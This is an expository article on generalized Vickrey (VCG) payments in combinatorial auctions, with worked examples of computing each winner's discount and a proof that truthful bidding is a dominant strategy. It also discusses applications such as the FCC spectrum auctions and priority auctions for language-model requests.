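# Generalized Vickrey Payments in Combinatorial Auctions

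## Bidding on bundles and the second-price idea

In a combinatorial auction, bidders may bid on bundles of items as well as on single items. A government selling radio frequencies, for example, might take bids on any set of regional licences. When the bidding closes, the auctioneer must decide who gets which items and how much each winner pays. Generalized Vickrey payments are a rule for deciding how much each winner pays. Each winner pays its bid minus a discount equal to the amount by which its bids raise the highest possible total of accepted bids. The rule extends an idea that the economist William Vickrey published in 1961 for the sale of a single item. Economists value it mainly because, under certain assumptions, no bidder can do better than by bidding honestly.

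### Why bidders want bundles

Some items, which economists call complements, are worth more together than apart. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) gives the example of a left shoe and a right shoe. It also describes a mobile phone operator that may value licences in two adjacent cities at more than the sum of their separate values, because its customers want to use their phones in both. Airport runway slots are an extreme case, since a take-off slot is of little use to an airline without a landing slot at the other end. According to *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022), that problem led Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin to introduce combinatorial auctions formally in 1982.

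When a seller auctions complements one at a time, a bidder may buy one item and then find the other too expensive. Suppose a bidder would pay up to 14 for items A and B together and has no use for either alone. It buys A for 6, and then the price of B rises to 10. The bidder must choose between paying 16 in all for a pair worth 14 and keeping a useless A that cost it 6. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues call this "exposure risk". A bidder who anticipates it may bid low on A or stay away, and the pair may then go to people who value it less.

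Letting bidders name their own bundles is simpler than having the seller package the items beforehand, because one bidder may want A with B while another wants B with C, and the seller seldom knows this in advance. An early recorded case is the sale of 70 residence sites in Alameda, California, in November 1922, where buyers could bid on single sites or on the whole property. The winning bids on single sites totaled $164,243.50, but after an appeal, a bid of $350,000 for the whole property won instead.

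### Values, bids and the choice of winners

The true value of bundle S to bidder i, in money, is v_i(S), and the value the bidder reports to the auctioneer is b_i(S). Only the bidder knows the value function v_i, which gives a number for every bundle. The auctioneer sees b_i, which may differ from v_i. Three items make seven possible bundles and twenty make more than a million, so a complete list of values is long even for a modest sale.

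Most of the theory assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a bidder's payoff is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. A bidder that wins a bundle worth 14 and pays 11 has a payoff of 3, and a bidder that wins nothing and pays nothing has a payoff of 0. The assumption leaves out budget limits, so a bidder that values a bundle at 14 can always pay 14. It also leaves out attitudes to risk, so a bidder values a certain gain of 3 the same as an even chance of gaining 6 or nothing. The standard model also assumes private values, meaning that a bundle's worth to one bidder does not depend on what the other bidders know.

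A small auction with three items, A, B and C, shows how the auctioneer picks the winners. There are four bids:

- Bidder 1 bids 14 for A and B together.
- Bidder 2 bids 6 for C.
- Bidder 3 bids 5 for A.
- Bidder 4 bids 12 for B and C together.

Bids are compatible if no item appears in more than one of them. Three pairs of bids are compatible: those of bidders 1 and 2, which total 20; bidders 3 and 4, which total 17; and bidders 2 and 3, which total 11. No single bid exceeds 14, so the auctioneer accepts the bids of bidders 1 and 2. Finding the set of compatible bids with the highest total is called the winner determination problem. V(N) is that highest total with all bidders present, here 20. The problem is easy to solve by hand with four bids, but it can be very hard to compute with thousands.

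An efficient allocation is the division of the items with the greatest total true value. Payments do not affect this total because they only transfer money from bidders to the seller. Winner determination, however, uses bids rather than true values. If the four bids above are honest, giving A and B to bidder 1 and C to bidder 2 is efficient. If some are not, even an optimal solution to the winner determination problem may be inefficient. Whether bidders are honest depends heavily on what they expect to pay.

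### What happens when winners pay their bids

The obvious payment rule, known as pay-as-bid or first-price, charges every winner the amount it bid. The rule is also common; Palacios-Huerta and colleagues record it for every procurement auction in their survey, including those for school meals in Chile and bus routes in London. But a bidder who bids its full value gains nothing by winning. To profit, it must bid less than its value, which economists call shading, and the less it bids, the more likely it is to lose.

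How much a bidder should shade its bid depends on its rivals. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey worked out a simple case with one item and N bidders whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. He analyzed the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, and pointed out that sealed pay-as-bid tenders pose the same problem. In equilibrium, every bidder bids (N − 1)/N of its value.

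To check this, suppose all the rivals follow the formula. A bid of b then beats any one of them with probability bN/(N − 1), and beats all N − 1 of them with probability (bN/(N − 1))^(N−1). A bidder with value v has an expected gain proportional to (v − b) × b^(N−1), which is largest at b = v(N − 1)/N. So no bidder gains by departing from the formula while the others follow it. If values run from 0 to 100, a bidder with a value of 60 bids 30 against one rival, 48 against four and 54 against nine.

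In this simple case, the item still goes to the bidder who values it most, because everyone shades their bid by the same fraction. The allocation can go wrong when bidders differ or when one of them guesses badly. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, describes a bidder who misjudges a rival's value. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 10 and the second at 8, but the first believes the second's value is only 5 and bids a little over 5. The second bidder can then win with a bid of 6. Vickrey adds that guessing takes effort, since each bidder has to study what the item is worth to the others and how they are likely to bid, as well as work out its own value.

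Bundles make the guessing even harder because winners depend on one another's bids. Suppose the four bids above are the true values and each winner pays its bid. If bidder 1 shades from 14 to 12 or bidder 2 shades from 6 to 4, but not both, their bids total 18 and still beat the 17 from bidders 3 and 4. Each would therefore like to shade while the other bids honestly. If both shade, their total falls to 16 and they lose, so the items go to bidders 3 and 4, who value them at 17, rather than to bidders 1 and 2, who value them at 20.

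### The second-price auction

Vickrey's remedy for a single item was to keep the sealed bids and change the payment. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives an example in which the winner bids 10, the highest losing bid is 8, and the winner pays 8.

Suppose the winner's true value is 10. Any bid above 8 wins the item at the same price of 8, so shading to 9 saves nothing. Shading to 7 loses the item and with it a profit of 2. Overbidding is no better. If the rival had bid 11, a bid of 12 would have won, at a price of 11, for a loss of 1. In general, a bidder with value v_1 that bids b_1 against a highest rival bid of b_2 has the expected payoff

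Prob(b_1 > b_2) × (v_1 − b_2).

The bidder controls only the first factor. It wants to win when v_1 is above b_2 and lose when v_1 is below b_2, and bidding exactly v_1 achieves both. Bidding one's value is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other bidders do. Researching rivals is then, in Vickrey's words, "entirely superfluous".

Charging the winner the second-highest bid makes honest bidding optimal because the winner would have lost by bidding below that level. A price that doesn't depend on the winner's own bid is not enough, as Vickrey showed by considering the third-highest bid. Under that rule, a bidder with a value of 10 who faces bids of 11 and 7 loses by bidding honestly, but would win with a bid of 12 and pay only 7. Bidders therefore bid above their values, and how far above again depends on what they expect others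 to bid.

Charging 8 to a bidder who offered 10 does not necessarily lose the seller money, because the same bidder would have offered less under pay-as-bid. If two bidders have values spread evenly from 0 to 100, the higher value averages about 67. Under pay-as-bid, the bidder with that value bids half of it, so the seller collects about 33 on average. Under the second-price rule, the seller collects the lower value, which also averages about 33. Vickrey found the same equality for any number of bidders in this symmetric case, but he found that either rule can bring in more when bidders differ in known ways. The equality applies to single items and gives no assurance about revenue from bundles.

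The second-price rule imitates an open ascending auction, where bidding stops at about the second-highest value because only one bidder is still interested. Vickrey wanted a sealed-bid procedure with the same outcome. The sealed version requires more trust in the seller, who could insert a fake bid just below the highest one, so he suggested that bidders submit their bids to a trustworthy third party.

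The payment of 8 is also the winner's bid of 10 minus a discount of 2, a description that carries over to bundles. With this bidder present, the best bid the seller can accept is 10, so V(N) is 10. Without it, the best is 8, written V(N without i). The discount is the difference between the two, which is the amount the bidder's presence adds. This description doesn't require a second-highest bid, which may not exist in an auction of bundles. For example, in the auction of A, B and C, only bidder 2 bids on C alone.

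### From Vickrey to "VCG"

Vickrey himself went beyond auctions of a single item. He began with a state agency that buys and sells a commodity and wants honest reports of supply and demand, and he found payments that would induce them. However, the agency would pay sellers more than it collected from buyers, and he doubted that the scheme could ever be worth its cost. He also studied auctions of several identical units, where a bidder who wins two units pays the sum of its rivals' two highest losing bids. If those bids are 12 and 11, the bidder pays 23. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, economists largely ignored this work for a decade.

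The next steps came from outside auction theory. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, dealt with goods that many people share, where each person is inclined to understate their demand and let the others pay. His scheme charges each person a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part depends on a preassigned share of the cost and on what everyone else reports, so nobody can change their own. The variable part applies to the extra units produced because of a person's report. For each of these units, the person pays its cost minus what the others say they would contribute. If the person reports truthfully, output rises exactly as long as another unit is worth that price to them.

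*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) addresses a different problem, which Groves had presented at a congress in 1970. The head of a conglomerate must divide resources among units whose managers know more than the head does and may gain by sending false information. Groves let each unit keep its own profit and added a payment equal to the profits the head expects the other units to make, minus a constant. Each manager's reward then rises and falls with the expected profit of the whole firm, so managers no longer gain by misleading the head.

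The name "Generalized Vickrey Auction" comes from *Generalized Vickrey Auctions* (MacKie-Mason and Varian, 1994), a short draft that extends Vickrey's auction to several goods, several units of each, and bidders who care about what others receive. Bidders report their utility functions, and a planner picks the allocation with the highest reported total. Each bidder pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the total that the others report for the chosen allocation. The first amount can be any function of the others' reports, so the general auction includes the whole family of schemes to which Groves's belongs. MacKie-Mason and Varian call one choice the "second-price" analogue, which sets the first amount at the best total the others could have reached if the bidder had not taken part. With that choice, a winner pays its bid minus what its bids add to the best total,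 which is the payment described here.

Varian called the generalized Vickrey auction part of the "folklore" of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for such situations, and said that it was essentially the Groves–Clarke mechanism. Most economists now write "VCG", for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Some use those letters for the whole family, but in work on combinatorial auctions "VCG payment" and "generalized Vickrey payment" normally mean the same thing. Varian has also adopted "VCG". Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, treat the single-item Vickrey auction as a special case of VCG and report that Google introduced a version of VCG in late 2012 to price advertisements on other companies' web pages.

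## How each winner's discount is computed

The auctioneer works out generalized Vickrey payments from the bids in five steps:

1. Collect the bids. Each bidder i names an amount b_i(S) for every bundle S that it wants. A bundle that it leaves out counts as a bid of 0.
2. Solve the winner determination problem with all the bids, accepting at most one bid from each bidder. The solution gives V(N) and the bundle S_i that each winner i receives.
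3. For each winner i in turn, strike out all of i's bids, keep everybody else's, and solve the problem again. The new highest total is V(N without i).
4. Subtract V(N without i) from V(N). The difference is winner i's Vickrey discount.
5. Charge each winner its bid for S_i minus its discount. Losers pay nothing.

As a formula, winner i pays

b_i(S_i) − [V(N) − V(N without i)].

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, calls the discount a refund. Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues (2002), in *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming*, count n + 1 problems for n bidders, one with all bidders present and one with each bidder removed in turn. The auctioneer can skip the losers, whose discounts are always zero, so an auction with two winners takes three solves, though each additional solve may be as hard as the first. The seller can also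 add restrictions, such as a cap on how many licences one company may hold. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that this makes no essential difference to the theory. The auctioneer has to apply the same restrictions in every solve.

### The four-bidder example

In the auction of A, B and C, bidder 1 bids 14 for AB, bidder 2 bids 6 for C, bidder 3 bids 5 for A and bidder 4 bids 12 for BC. Bidders 1 and 2 win, and V(N) is 20.

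Without bidder 1, three bids remain. Bidders 2 and 4 both want C, so the auctioneer can combine bidder 3's bid with either of theirs, for a total of 11 or 17. V(N without 1) is therefore 17. Bidder 1's discount is 20 − 17 = 3, so bidder 1 pays 14 − 3 = 11.

Without bidder 2, the auctioneer can accept either bidder 1's bid of 14 alone or the bids of bidders 3 and 4, which again total 17. Bidder 2's discount is also 3, and it pays 6 − 3 = 3.

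The seller collects 11 + 3 = 14, less than the 17 that bidders 3 and 4 together offered. The outcome is therefore outside the core, meaning that the seller and these two losing bidders could all gain by dealing among themselves.

An easy mistake in step 3 is to reassign only the items that bidder 1 won. When bidder 1's bids are removed, bidder 2 also drops out of the winning set, even though its own bid is unchanged. If the auctioneer instead left C with bidder 2 and looked for the next-best use of A and B, it would find only the bid of 5 for A, and bidder 1 would pay 5. But bidder 1 would have lost with any bid below 11, because its bid and bidder 2's 6 together have to reach 17. The correct payment is 11, the lowest bid with which bidder 1 could have won, just as a second-price winner pays the lowest bid that would have been enough. Similarly, bidder 2 needed to bid at least 3 to bring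 the total with bidder 1's 14 up to 17.

Another mistake is to strike out only the winning bid. Rothkopf's description has the auctioneer omit all of that bidder's bids, which matters when a bidder bids on more than one bundle. Suppose bidder 1 also bids 7 for A alone, as an alternative to AB. The winners stay the same, since 7 plus bidder 4's 12 makes only 19. If the auctioneer struck out only the bid of 14, the best remaining total would be 19, the discount would shrink to 1 and bidder 1 would pay 13, which is 2 more than if it had not bid on A. If the auctioneer strikes out both bids, the best total is 17 and bidder 1 pays 11 as before. The extra bid does raise bidder 2's payment from 3 to 5, because the best total without bidder 2 is now 19 rather than 17.

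### A formula without the winner's own bid

Many authors write the payment in a different way:

V(N without i) − (the total of the other bidders' accepted bids).

The two formulas always give the same number. V(N) is the sum of all the accepted bids, so it consists of i's accepted bid plus everyone else's:

V(N) = b_i(S_i) + (others' accepted bids).

Putting this into the bid-minus-discount formula gives

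b_i(S_i) − [b_i(S_i) + (others' accepted bids) − V(N without i)],

and the two copies of b_i(S_i) cancel, which leaves V(N without i) − (others' accepted bids). In the example, bidder 1 pays 17 − 6 = 11 and bidder 2 pays 17 − 14 = 3.

In this form, the payment is the value the other bidders lose because the winner takes part, measured by their own bids. Without bidder 1, the others would have won bundles for which they bid 17. With bidder 1, they win only C, for which bidder 2 bid 6. The difference of 11 is the opportunity cost of giving A and B to bidder 1. Under this formula, a winner's own bid affects which bundle it gets but not what it pays for that bundle.

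The bid-minus-discount formula makes the winner's gain easier to see. If bidder i bids its true value for S_i, its payoff equals the discount. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this amount the bidder's marginal product because it is what the bidder adds to the total value available.

When the winner determination problem has more than one solution, a bidder's discount is also the same whichever one the auctioneer picks. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (Lahaie and Lubin, 2026) notes that the bidder's payment can depend on this choice, but its payoff cannot. Suppose there are two items, and each of two bidders wants at most one of them. The first bids 10 for A and 6 for B, and the second bids 9 for A and 5 for B. Both ways of assigning one item to each bidder give a total of 15. Without the first bidder the best total is 9, and without the second it is 10, so the discounts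 are 6 and 5. If the first bidder gets A, it pays 4 and the second pays nothing for B. If they swap items, the first pays nothing for B and the second pays 4 for A. If both bid honestly, their payoffs are 6 and 5 in either case.

### Why the discount lies between zero and the bid

A discount cannot be negative. Any set of compatible bids that the auctioneer could accept without bidder i is still available when i takes part, so V(N) is at least V(N without i). Winners therefore never pay more than they bid.

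A discount cannot exceed the bid either. Suppose the auctioneer strikes out winner i and simply keeps the other accepted bids. They are still compatible with one another, and their total is V(N) − b_i(S_i). Solving the problem again can only match or improve on that, so

V(N without i) ≥ V(N) − b_i(S_i).

Rearranging gives V(N) − V(N without i) ≤ b_i(S_i), so the payment is at least zero.

A loser's bids don't count towards V(N), so removing them leaves the winning set available and the highest total unchanged. The loser's discount and accepted bid are both zero, so it pays zero.

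A winner's discount can range from zero to its full bid. If bidder 3 had bid 8 for A instead of 5, both pairs of bids would have totaled 20. Bidders 1 and 2, if the tie were broken in their favor, would have received no discount and paid their full bids of 14 and 6. A winner pays nothing when the other bidders' accepted bids would total no more without it.

That happened in the Broadcast Incentive Auction of 2016–17, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved frequencies from television broadcasters to mobile phone companies. One stage settled how many blocks of spectrum each company won, and an assignment stage with VCG payments then decided which blocks each company got. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* (Maniyar, 2026) gives the figures for the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for blocks B, C and D, and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7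 million for E, F and G. Both companies got those blocks and paid nothing at this stage, because each company's discount equaled its bid.

### Two meanings of "revenue"

The discount is the bidder's contribution to pay-as-bid revenue, V(N), which is what the seller would collect if the winners paid these same bids in full. Writers sometimes call it a contribution to the seller's revenue, which is correct only in this sense. Maniyar shows algebraically that the seller's cash revenue is V(N) minus the sum of all the discounts, which in the four-bidder example is 20 − 3 − 3 = 14.

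We can see how much the two measures can differ by leaving out each of the four bidders in turn and rerunning the entire auction, including payments.

| Bidders present | Pay-as-bid revenue | Payments | Cash revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | Bidder 1 pays 11, bidder 2 pays 3 | 14 |
| All but bidder 1 | 17 | Bidder 3 pays 0, bidder 4 pays 6 | 6 |
| All but bidder 2 | 17 | Bidder 3 pays 2, bidder 4 pays 9 | 11 |
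| All but bidder 3 | 20 | Bidder 1 pays 6, bidder 2 pays 0 | 6 |
| All but bidder 4 | 20 | Bidder 1 pays 5, bidder 2 pays 0 | 5 |

Without bidder 1, pay-as-bid revenue would fall from 20 to 17, which matches bidder 1's discount of 3. Cash revenue would fall by 8. Without bidder 2, both happen to fall by 3. Bidders 3 and 4 add nothing to pay-as-bid revenue and get no discount, but if either were absent, the seller would collect less than half as much cash, because their losing bids determine what the winners pay.

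A bidder can raise pay-as-bid revenue, the total of the accepted bids, while lowering cash revenue. In an example of Rothkopf's, one bidder offers $2 for items a, b and c together, and three others offer $1 each, one for each item. The three small bidders win with a total of $3. If any one of them were missing, the best total would be $2, so each gets a $1 discount and pays nothing. Rothkopf says that "the revenue would be $2" in that case, meaning the total of the accepted bids, but the seller would also collect $2 in cash. Each small bidder therefore raises pay-as-bid revenue by $1 and lowers cash revenue by $2.

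"Marginal contribution to revenue" has a more literal meaning in auctions where prices rise until demand matches supply. In *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations*, Mishra and Parkes (2004) design auctions of this kind that end by giving each winner a discount equal to its marginal contribution to the seller's revenue at the final prices, with revenue again counted before discounts. They note that their rule reduces to the standard one when each bidder's final price for every bundle equals its value for that bundle. In a sealed-bid auction, the bids take the place of those prices.

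### Several units and unequal prices

The same procedure works when the items are identical. MacKie-Mason and Varian give an example with three units of one good. Bidder 1 would pay 10 for its first unit, 8 for a second and 6 for a third, and bidder 2 would pay 9, 7 and 5. The three highest of these amounts are 10, 9 and 8, so bidder 1 gets two units, bidder 2 gets one, and V(N) is 27.

Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would take all three units, for a total value of 21. Bidder 1's discount is therefore 27 − 21 = 6, and it pays 18 − 6 = 12. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would take all three units, for a total value of 24. Bidder 2's discount is therefore 27 − 24 = 3, and it pays 9 − 3 = 6. The opportunity cost formula gives the same payments more directly. Bidder 1's two units would have been worth 7 + 5 = 12 to bidder 2, and bidder 2's one unit would have been worth 6 to bidder 1.

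The bidders pay less than they would if the seller charged everyone one market-clearing price. Here that price would be between 7 and 8, since bidder 1 must still want its second unit and bidder 2 must not want a second. At 7 a unit, bidder 1 would pay 14 instead of 12, and bidder 2 would pay 7 instead of 6. Ausubel and Milgrom explain the gap by pricing each unit separately. For its r-th unit, a bidder pays the clearing price that would have resulted if it had asked for only r units, so its demand for further units doesn't raise the price of that unit. The highest rejected offer would have been bidder 2's 5 if bidder 1 had asked for one unit, and bidder 2's 7 if it had asked for two, so bidder 1 pays 5 + 7 = 12.

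Two bidders can therefore pay very different amounts for identical items, even when their winning bids are the same. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, two identical items are for sale. Bidder 1 bids 12 for one item and 13 for both, while bidder 2 bids 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, and their winning bids total 24. Without bidder 1, the seller could accept bidder 2's bid of 20 for both items, so bidder 1 pays 20 − 12 = 8. Without bidder 2, the best bid would be bidder 1's 13 for both, so bidder 2 pays 13 − 12 = 1. Ausubel and Milgrom report that some people consider Vickrey auctions unfair because of such differences.

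The prices differ because neither bidder competes against itself. Bidder 1's item would have been worth another 8 to bidder 2, while bidder 2's item would have been worth only another 1 to bidder 1. Bidder 2 therefore pays less, even though it values a second item more, because its rival values one less. Charging both bidders 8, the lowest price at which neither would ask for a second item, might look fairer, but it would give bidder 2 a reason to lie that it doesn't have under the Vickrey rule. That price comes from bidder 2's own bid for the pair, and it would drop to 1 for both bidders if bidder 2 claimed to have no use for a second item.

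The example also shows why VCG payments are not prices in the usual sense. Lahaie and Lubin note that a price list covers every bundle a bidder might buy, whereas a VCG payment is a charge only for the bundle the bidder received. The auctioneer could not post 8 and 1 as prices for the two items and let the bidders choose.

### What "leaving a bidder out" means

The auctioneer can calculate V(N without i) either by leaving bidder i out or by setting all of its bids to zero. In the auctions above, both methods give the same total, because a bidder who bids zero can be left with nothing, and the others then have the same choices as if it were absent. In some settings, however, a bidder's presence changes which outcomes are possible, and the auctioneer should then set the bids to zero.

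*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies such a setting, in which a company that runs a large language model receives more requests than it can serve at once, and users bid to have theirs served sooner. A request's priority is the share of the other requests in the batch that come after it, so it is 1 for the first and 0 for the last. A user's bid is the amount they would pay to move from last place to first, and the value of places in between is proportional to priority.

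Suppose three users have one request each and bid 8, 4 and 0, and the company may serve them in any order. The best order is from highest bid to lowest. The requests then have priorities of 1, ½ and 0, so the total is 8 × 1 + 4 × ½ + 0 × 0 = 10. If the company deletes the third user's request, the user who bid 8 is still first, but the one who bid 4 is now last and has a priority of 0, so the best total is 8. The opportunity-cost formula therefore sets the third user's payment at 8 − 10 = −2. The company would have to pay that user 2 for being last, and anybody could make money by sending in requests they did not need.

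The third user's bid is already zero, so if the company keeps the request in the batch and sets its bid to zero, the best total stays at 10 and the third user pays nothing. The user who bid 8 also pays a sensible amount, 2, because setting that bid to zero would move the user who bid 4 up to first place and raise their value from 2 to 4.

In the language-model setting, the company saves computation by serving requests with the same opening text one after another, so the permitted orders depend on which requests are in the batch, and deleting one can change them. Harris and colleagues describe the zero bid as the "weakest" report a user could make. As in an ordinary auction, payments computed with user i's bids set to zero cannot be negative, because the others' best total is then at least what they get in the chosen order. MacKie-Mason and Varian's general formula already works this way,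 since it fixes the absent bidder's action at zero and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged.

The same distinction probably explains why U.S. Cellular paid nothing in the FCC sale near DeKalb and Kenosha. A third company, Dish Network, had bid about $237,000 for block G, but U.S. Cellular received G and Dish received A. If the FCC had computed the payments as though U.S. Cellular did not exist, Dish could have taken G while T-Mobile kept B, C and D. The others' total would have been about $237,000 higher, and U.S. Cellular would have owed that amount. The zero payment makes sense if U.S. Cellular still had to receive three adjacent blocks even with its bids set to zero, because giving G to Dish and B, C and D to T-Mobile would have left A, E and F, which are not all adjacent.

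The FCC's *Auction 110 Assignment Phase Technical Guide* (2021) gives such a rule for a later sale. Every company that won blocks in the main phase gets adjacent blocks within each category of spectrum, even if it doesn't bid in the assignment phase. The system treats a missing bid as zero. The FCC also made sure that no group of bidders would have paid more for a different assignment, so the payments in that sale are not plain Vickrey payments.

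## Why truthful bidding is optimal

Honest bidding is a dominant strategy under generalized Vickrey payments, as it is in the second-price auction. The proof uses the payment formula that leaves out the winner's own bid.

### The proof

We hold the other bidders' bids fixed, whether or not they are honest, and let bidder i bid anything. Bidder i receives a bundle S_i, which may be empty.

1. Bidder i's payoff is the true value of its bundle minus its payment, or v_i(S_i) − payment.
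2. The payment is V(N without i) − (others' accepted bids). Putting this into step 1 gives: payoff = [v_i(S_i) + (others' accepted bids)] − V(N without i).
3. The auctioneer computes V(N without i) from the others' bids alone, so bidder i cannot change it. Bidder i can influence only the sum in square brackets, and it wants that sum to be as large as possible.
4. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest b_i(S_i) + (others' accepted bids). If bidder i is honest, b_i is the same as v_i, so the auctioneer is maximizing the sum in brackets on bidder i's behalf.
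5. If bidder i bids anything else, the auctioneer still picks one of the same possible allocations. The sum in brackets cannot then be higher than the maximum that honest bidding would have produced.

The argument covers every kind of misreport, including overstating one bundle while understating another. If all bidders are honest, the allocation that maximizes total reported value also maximizes total true value, so it is efficient.

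Computers have checked the proof too. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022), in *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, wrote a version for Coq, a program that verifies every logical step. They wanted to run a VCG auction on a blockchain, and they report that defining the auction and proving it truthful took "just a few lines" of code. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describes a much larger library of economic proofs, written by language models and checked by Lean, a program similar to Coq. The library includes tools for VCG-style auctions. Such checks confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a real auction satisfies them.

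### Checking it on the four-bidder auction

In the auction of A, B and C, bidder 1 bids 14 for AB, bidder 2 bids 6 for C, bidder 3 bids 5 for A and bidder 4 bids 12 for BC. Suppose AB is worth 14 to bidder 1. Bidder 1 wins AB with any bid above 11 and pays 11.

Bidder 1 therefore has the same payoff of 3 whether it bids 12, 14 or 100. If it bids 10 in the hope of a lower price, it loses the auction and its payoff falls to 0. If AB is worth only 9 to bidder 1, a truthful bid loses and gives a payoff of 0, while a bid of 12 wins at a price of 11, for a loss of 2. An untruthful bid changes the result only by making the bidder win at a price above its value or lose when the price is below it.

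Bidder 1 could also bid on other bundles. For each, it would pay 17 minus the most that the others have bid for the remaining items. The table covers the case where AB is worth 14 to bidder 1, C adds nothing, and neither A nor B is worth anything alone.

| Bundle bidder 1 wins | Others' best total for the rest | Payment | Value to bidder 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
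| A | 12 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 11 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 5 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| AB | 6 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| AC | 0 | 17 | 0 | −17 |
| BC | 5 | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| ABC | 0 | 17 | 14 | −3 |

Bidder 1's bids determine which row it gets but don't affect the payment column. If it bids honestly, the auctioneer picks the row that gives it the highest payoff. Each other bidder faces a different list of payments, because the list depends on the bids of that bidder's rivals.

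### Where the assumptions come in

Step 1 relies on quasi-linear utility, so it does not cover a bidder who values AB at 14 but can raise only 10. It also relies on private values, because a bidder who would revise its estimate after learning what its rivals know has no fixed v_i to report.

Step 3 requires each bidder to have a single identity. If bidder i also bids under a false name, the auctioneer counts those bids among the others', so bidder i can partly control V(N without i). Two bidders who coordinate their bids, or a seller who inserts fake bids, can influence this value in much the same way. A bidder who suspects the seller of inserting fake bids has a good reason to bid less.

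Step 4 requires the auctioneer to find the exact maximum. If the auctioneer settles for a set of bids that isn't the best, a bidder may get a better result by misreporting.

The proof also assumes that no other auction matters to the bidder. Rothkopf repeats an example by Juda in which Alice needs a ton of sand before Wednesday and values it at $1,000. Bob will auction one ton on Monday and another on Tuesday, both under Vickrey's rule. If Alice were sure of getting Tuesday's sand for $600, she should not pay more than $600 on Monday. In practice she has to guess Tuesday's price, so she no longer has a dominant strategy on Monday. Harris and colleagues note a similar limit in their auction for faster service from a language model. Honest bidding is optimal within one batch of requests, but a user who bids honestly with a single budget for many batches could run out of money too early.

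An honest bid can also cost a bidder money after the auction. Rothkopf imagines a contractor who wins a government project with an honest bid of $100 million when the next-lowest bid is $150 million. The contractor is due a profit of $50 million, but if the bids are public, the banks and labor unions it must then negotiate with know how much it can spare. It might have done better to bid above its true cost.

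### Why an honest bidder never loses money

When bidder i is honest, the sum in brackets in step 2 equals V(N), so its payoff is

V(N) − V(N without i).

An honest bidder's profit equals its Vickrey discount, which cannot be negative, so it never loses by taking part, even if its rivals bid foolishly. Economists call this property voluntary participation or individual rationality. It protects only honest bidders, which is why the bidder who offered 12 for a bundle worth 9 could lose 2.

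If the other bidders are honest too, V(N) and V(N without i) are totals of true value, and bidder i's payoff is exactly what it adds to the total. Because it receives everything it adds, it has no reason to mislead the auctioneer about which allocation has the largest total value.

### Why other payment rules fail

The proof still works if the auctioneer replaces V(N without i) with any other function h_i of the others' bids. For example, the auctioneer could add a flat entry fee of 2 to the usual payment. All such rules belong to the Groves family.

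Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no rule outside this family can make both honesty optimal and the allocation efficient if people may have any values. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that the same is true under most natural restrictions on which values people may have.

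We can see why in the four-bidder auction. Suppose AB is worth w to bidder 1, where w is between 0 and 20, and the other bids are as before. Efficiency requires that bidder 1 win when w is above 11. Suppose also that bidder 1 pays nothing if it loses. It must then pay the same price P for every winning value it could report, or it would report the one with the lowest price. If P were above 11, bidder 1 would prefer to lose when w is just over 11. If P were below 11, it would overstate w to win when w is just under 11. So P must be 11.

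Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general version using the envelope theorem, a result from calculus. In the proof, the bidder's values rise smoothly from zero for every bundle at t = 0 to their true levels at t = 1. At stage t, v(S, t) is the value of bundle S, S(t) is the bundle that the efficient allocation gives the bidder, and U(t) is the bidder's payoff from honest bidding.

A small rise in t has two effects on U. The bundle the bidder wins becomes more valuable, and the bidder's honest report changes, which could alter its bundle and its payment. But the honest report was already the best one available, so a tiny change in the report makes almost no difference to the payoff, just as a small step makes almost no difference to one's height at the top of a smooth hill. Only the first effect remains, and adding it up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

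U(1) − U(0) = ∫₀¹ ∂v(S(t), t)/∂t dt.

The right-hand side contains no payments. Two auctions that are both truthful and efficient give the bidder the same bundle at each point along the path, so its payoff increases by the same amount in both. If losers pay nothing, U(0) is zero in both auctions, so the bidder's final payoff and payment are also the same.

Let bidder 1's value for AB be 14t. Bidder 1 wins once t passes 11/14, after which its payoff rises at a rate of 14. The integral is 14 × (1 − 11/14) = 3, so the payment is 14 − 3 = 11, as before. The formula holds even though the bundle bidder 1 receives changes abruptly at t = 11/14.

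Without the condition that losers pay nothing, the payment can also include an amount that depends on the others' bids, so h_i is free. According to the lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, h_i is determined if participation is voluntary and the seller never pays anyone to take part. If a bidder values everything at zero, the others get V(N without i) between them, so this bidder pays h_i − V(N without i). This payment cannot be positive, because participation is voluntary, or negative, because the seller never pays bidders. Therefore h_i equals V(N without i), which gives the VCG payment.

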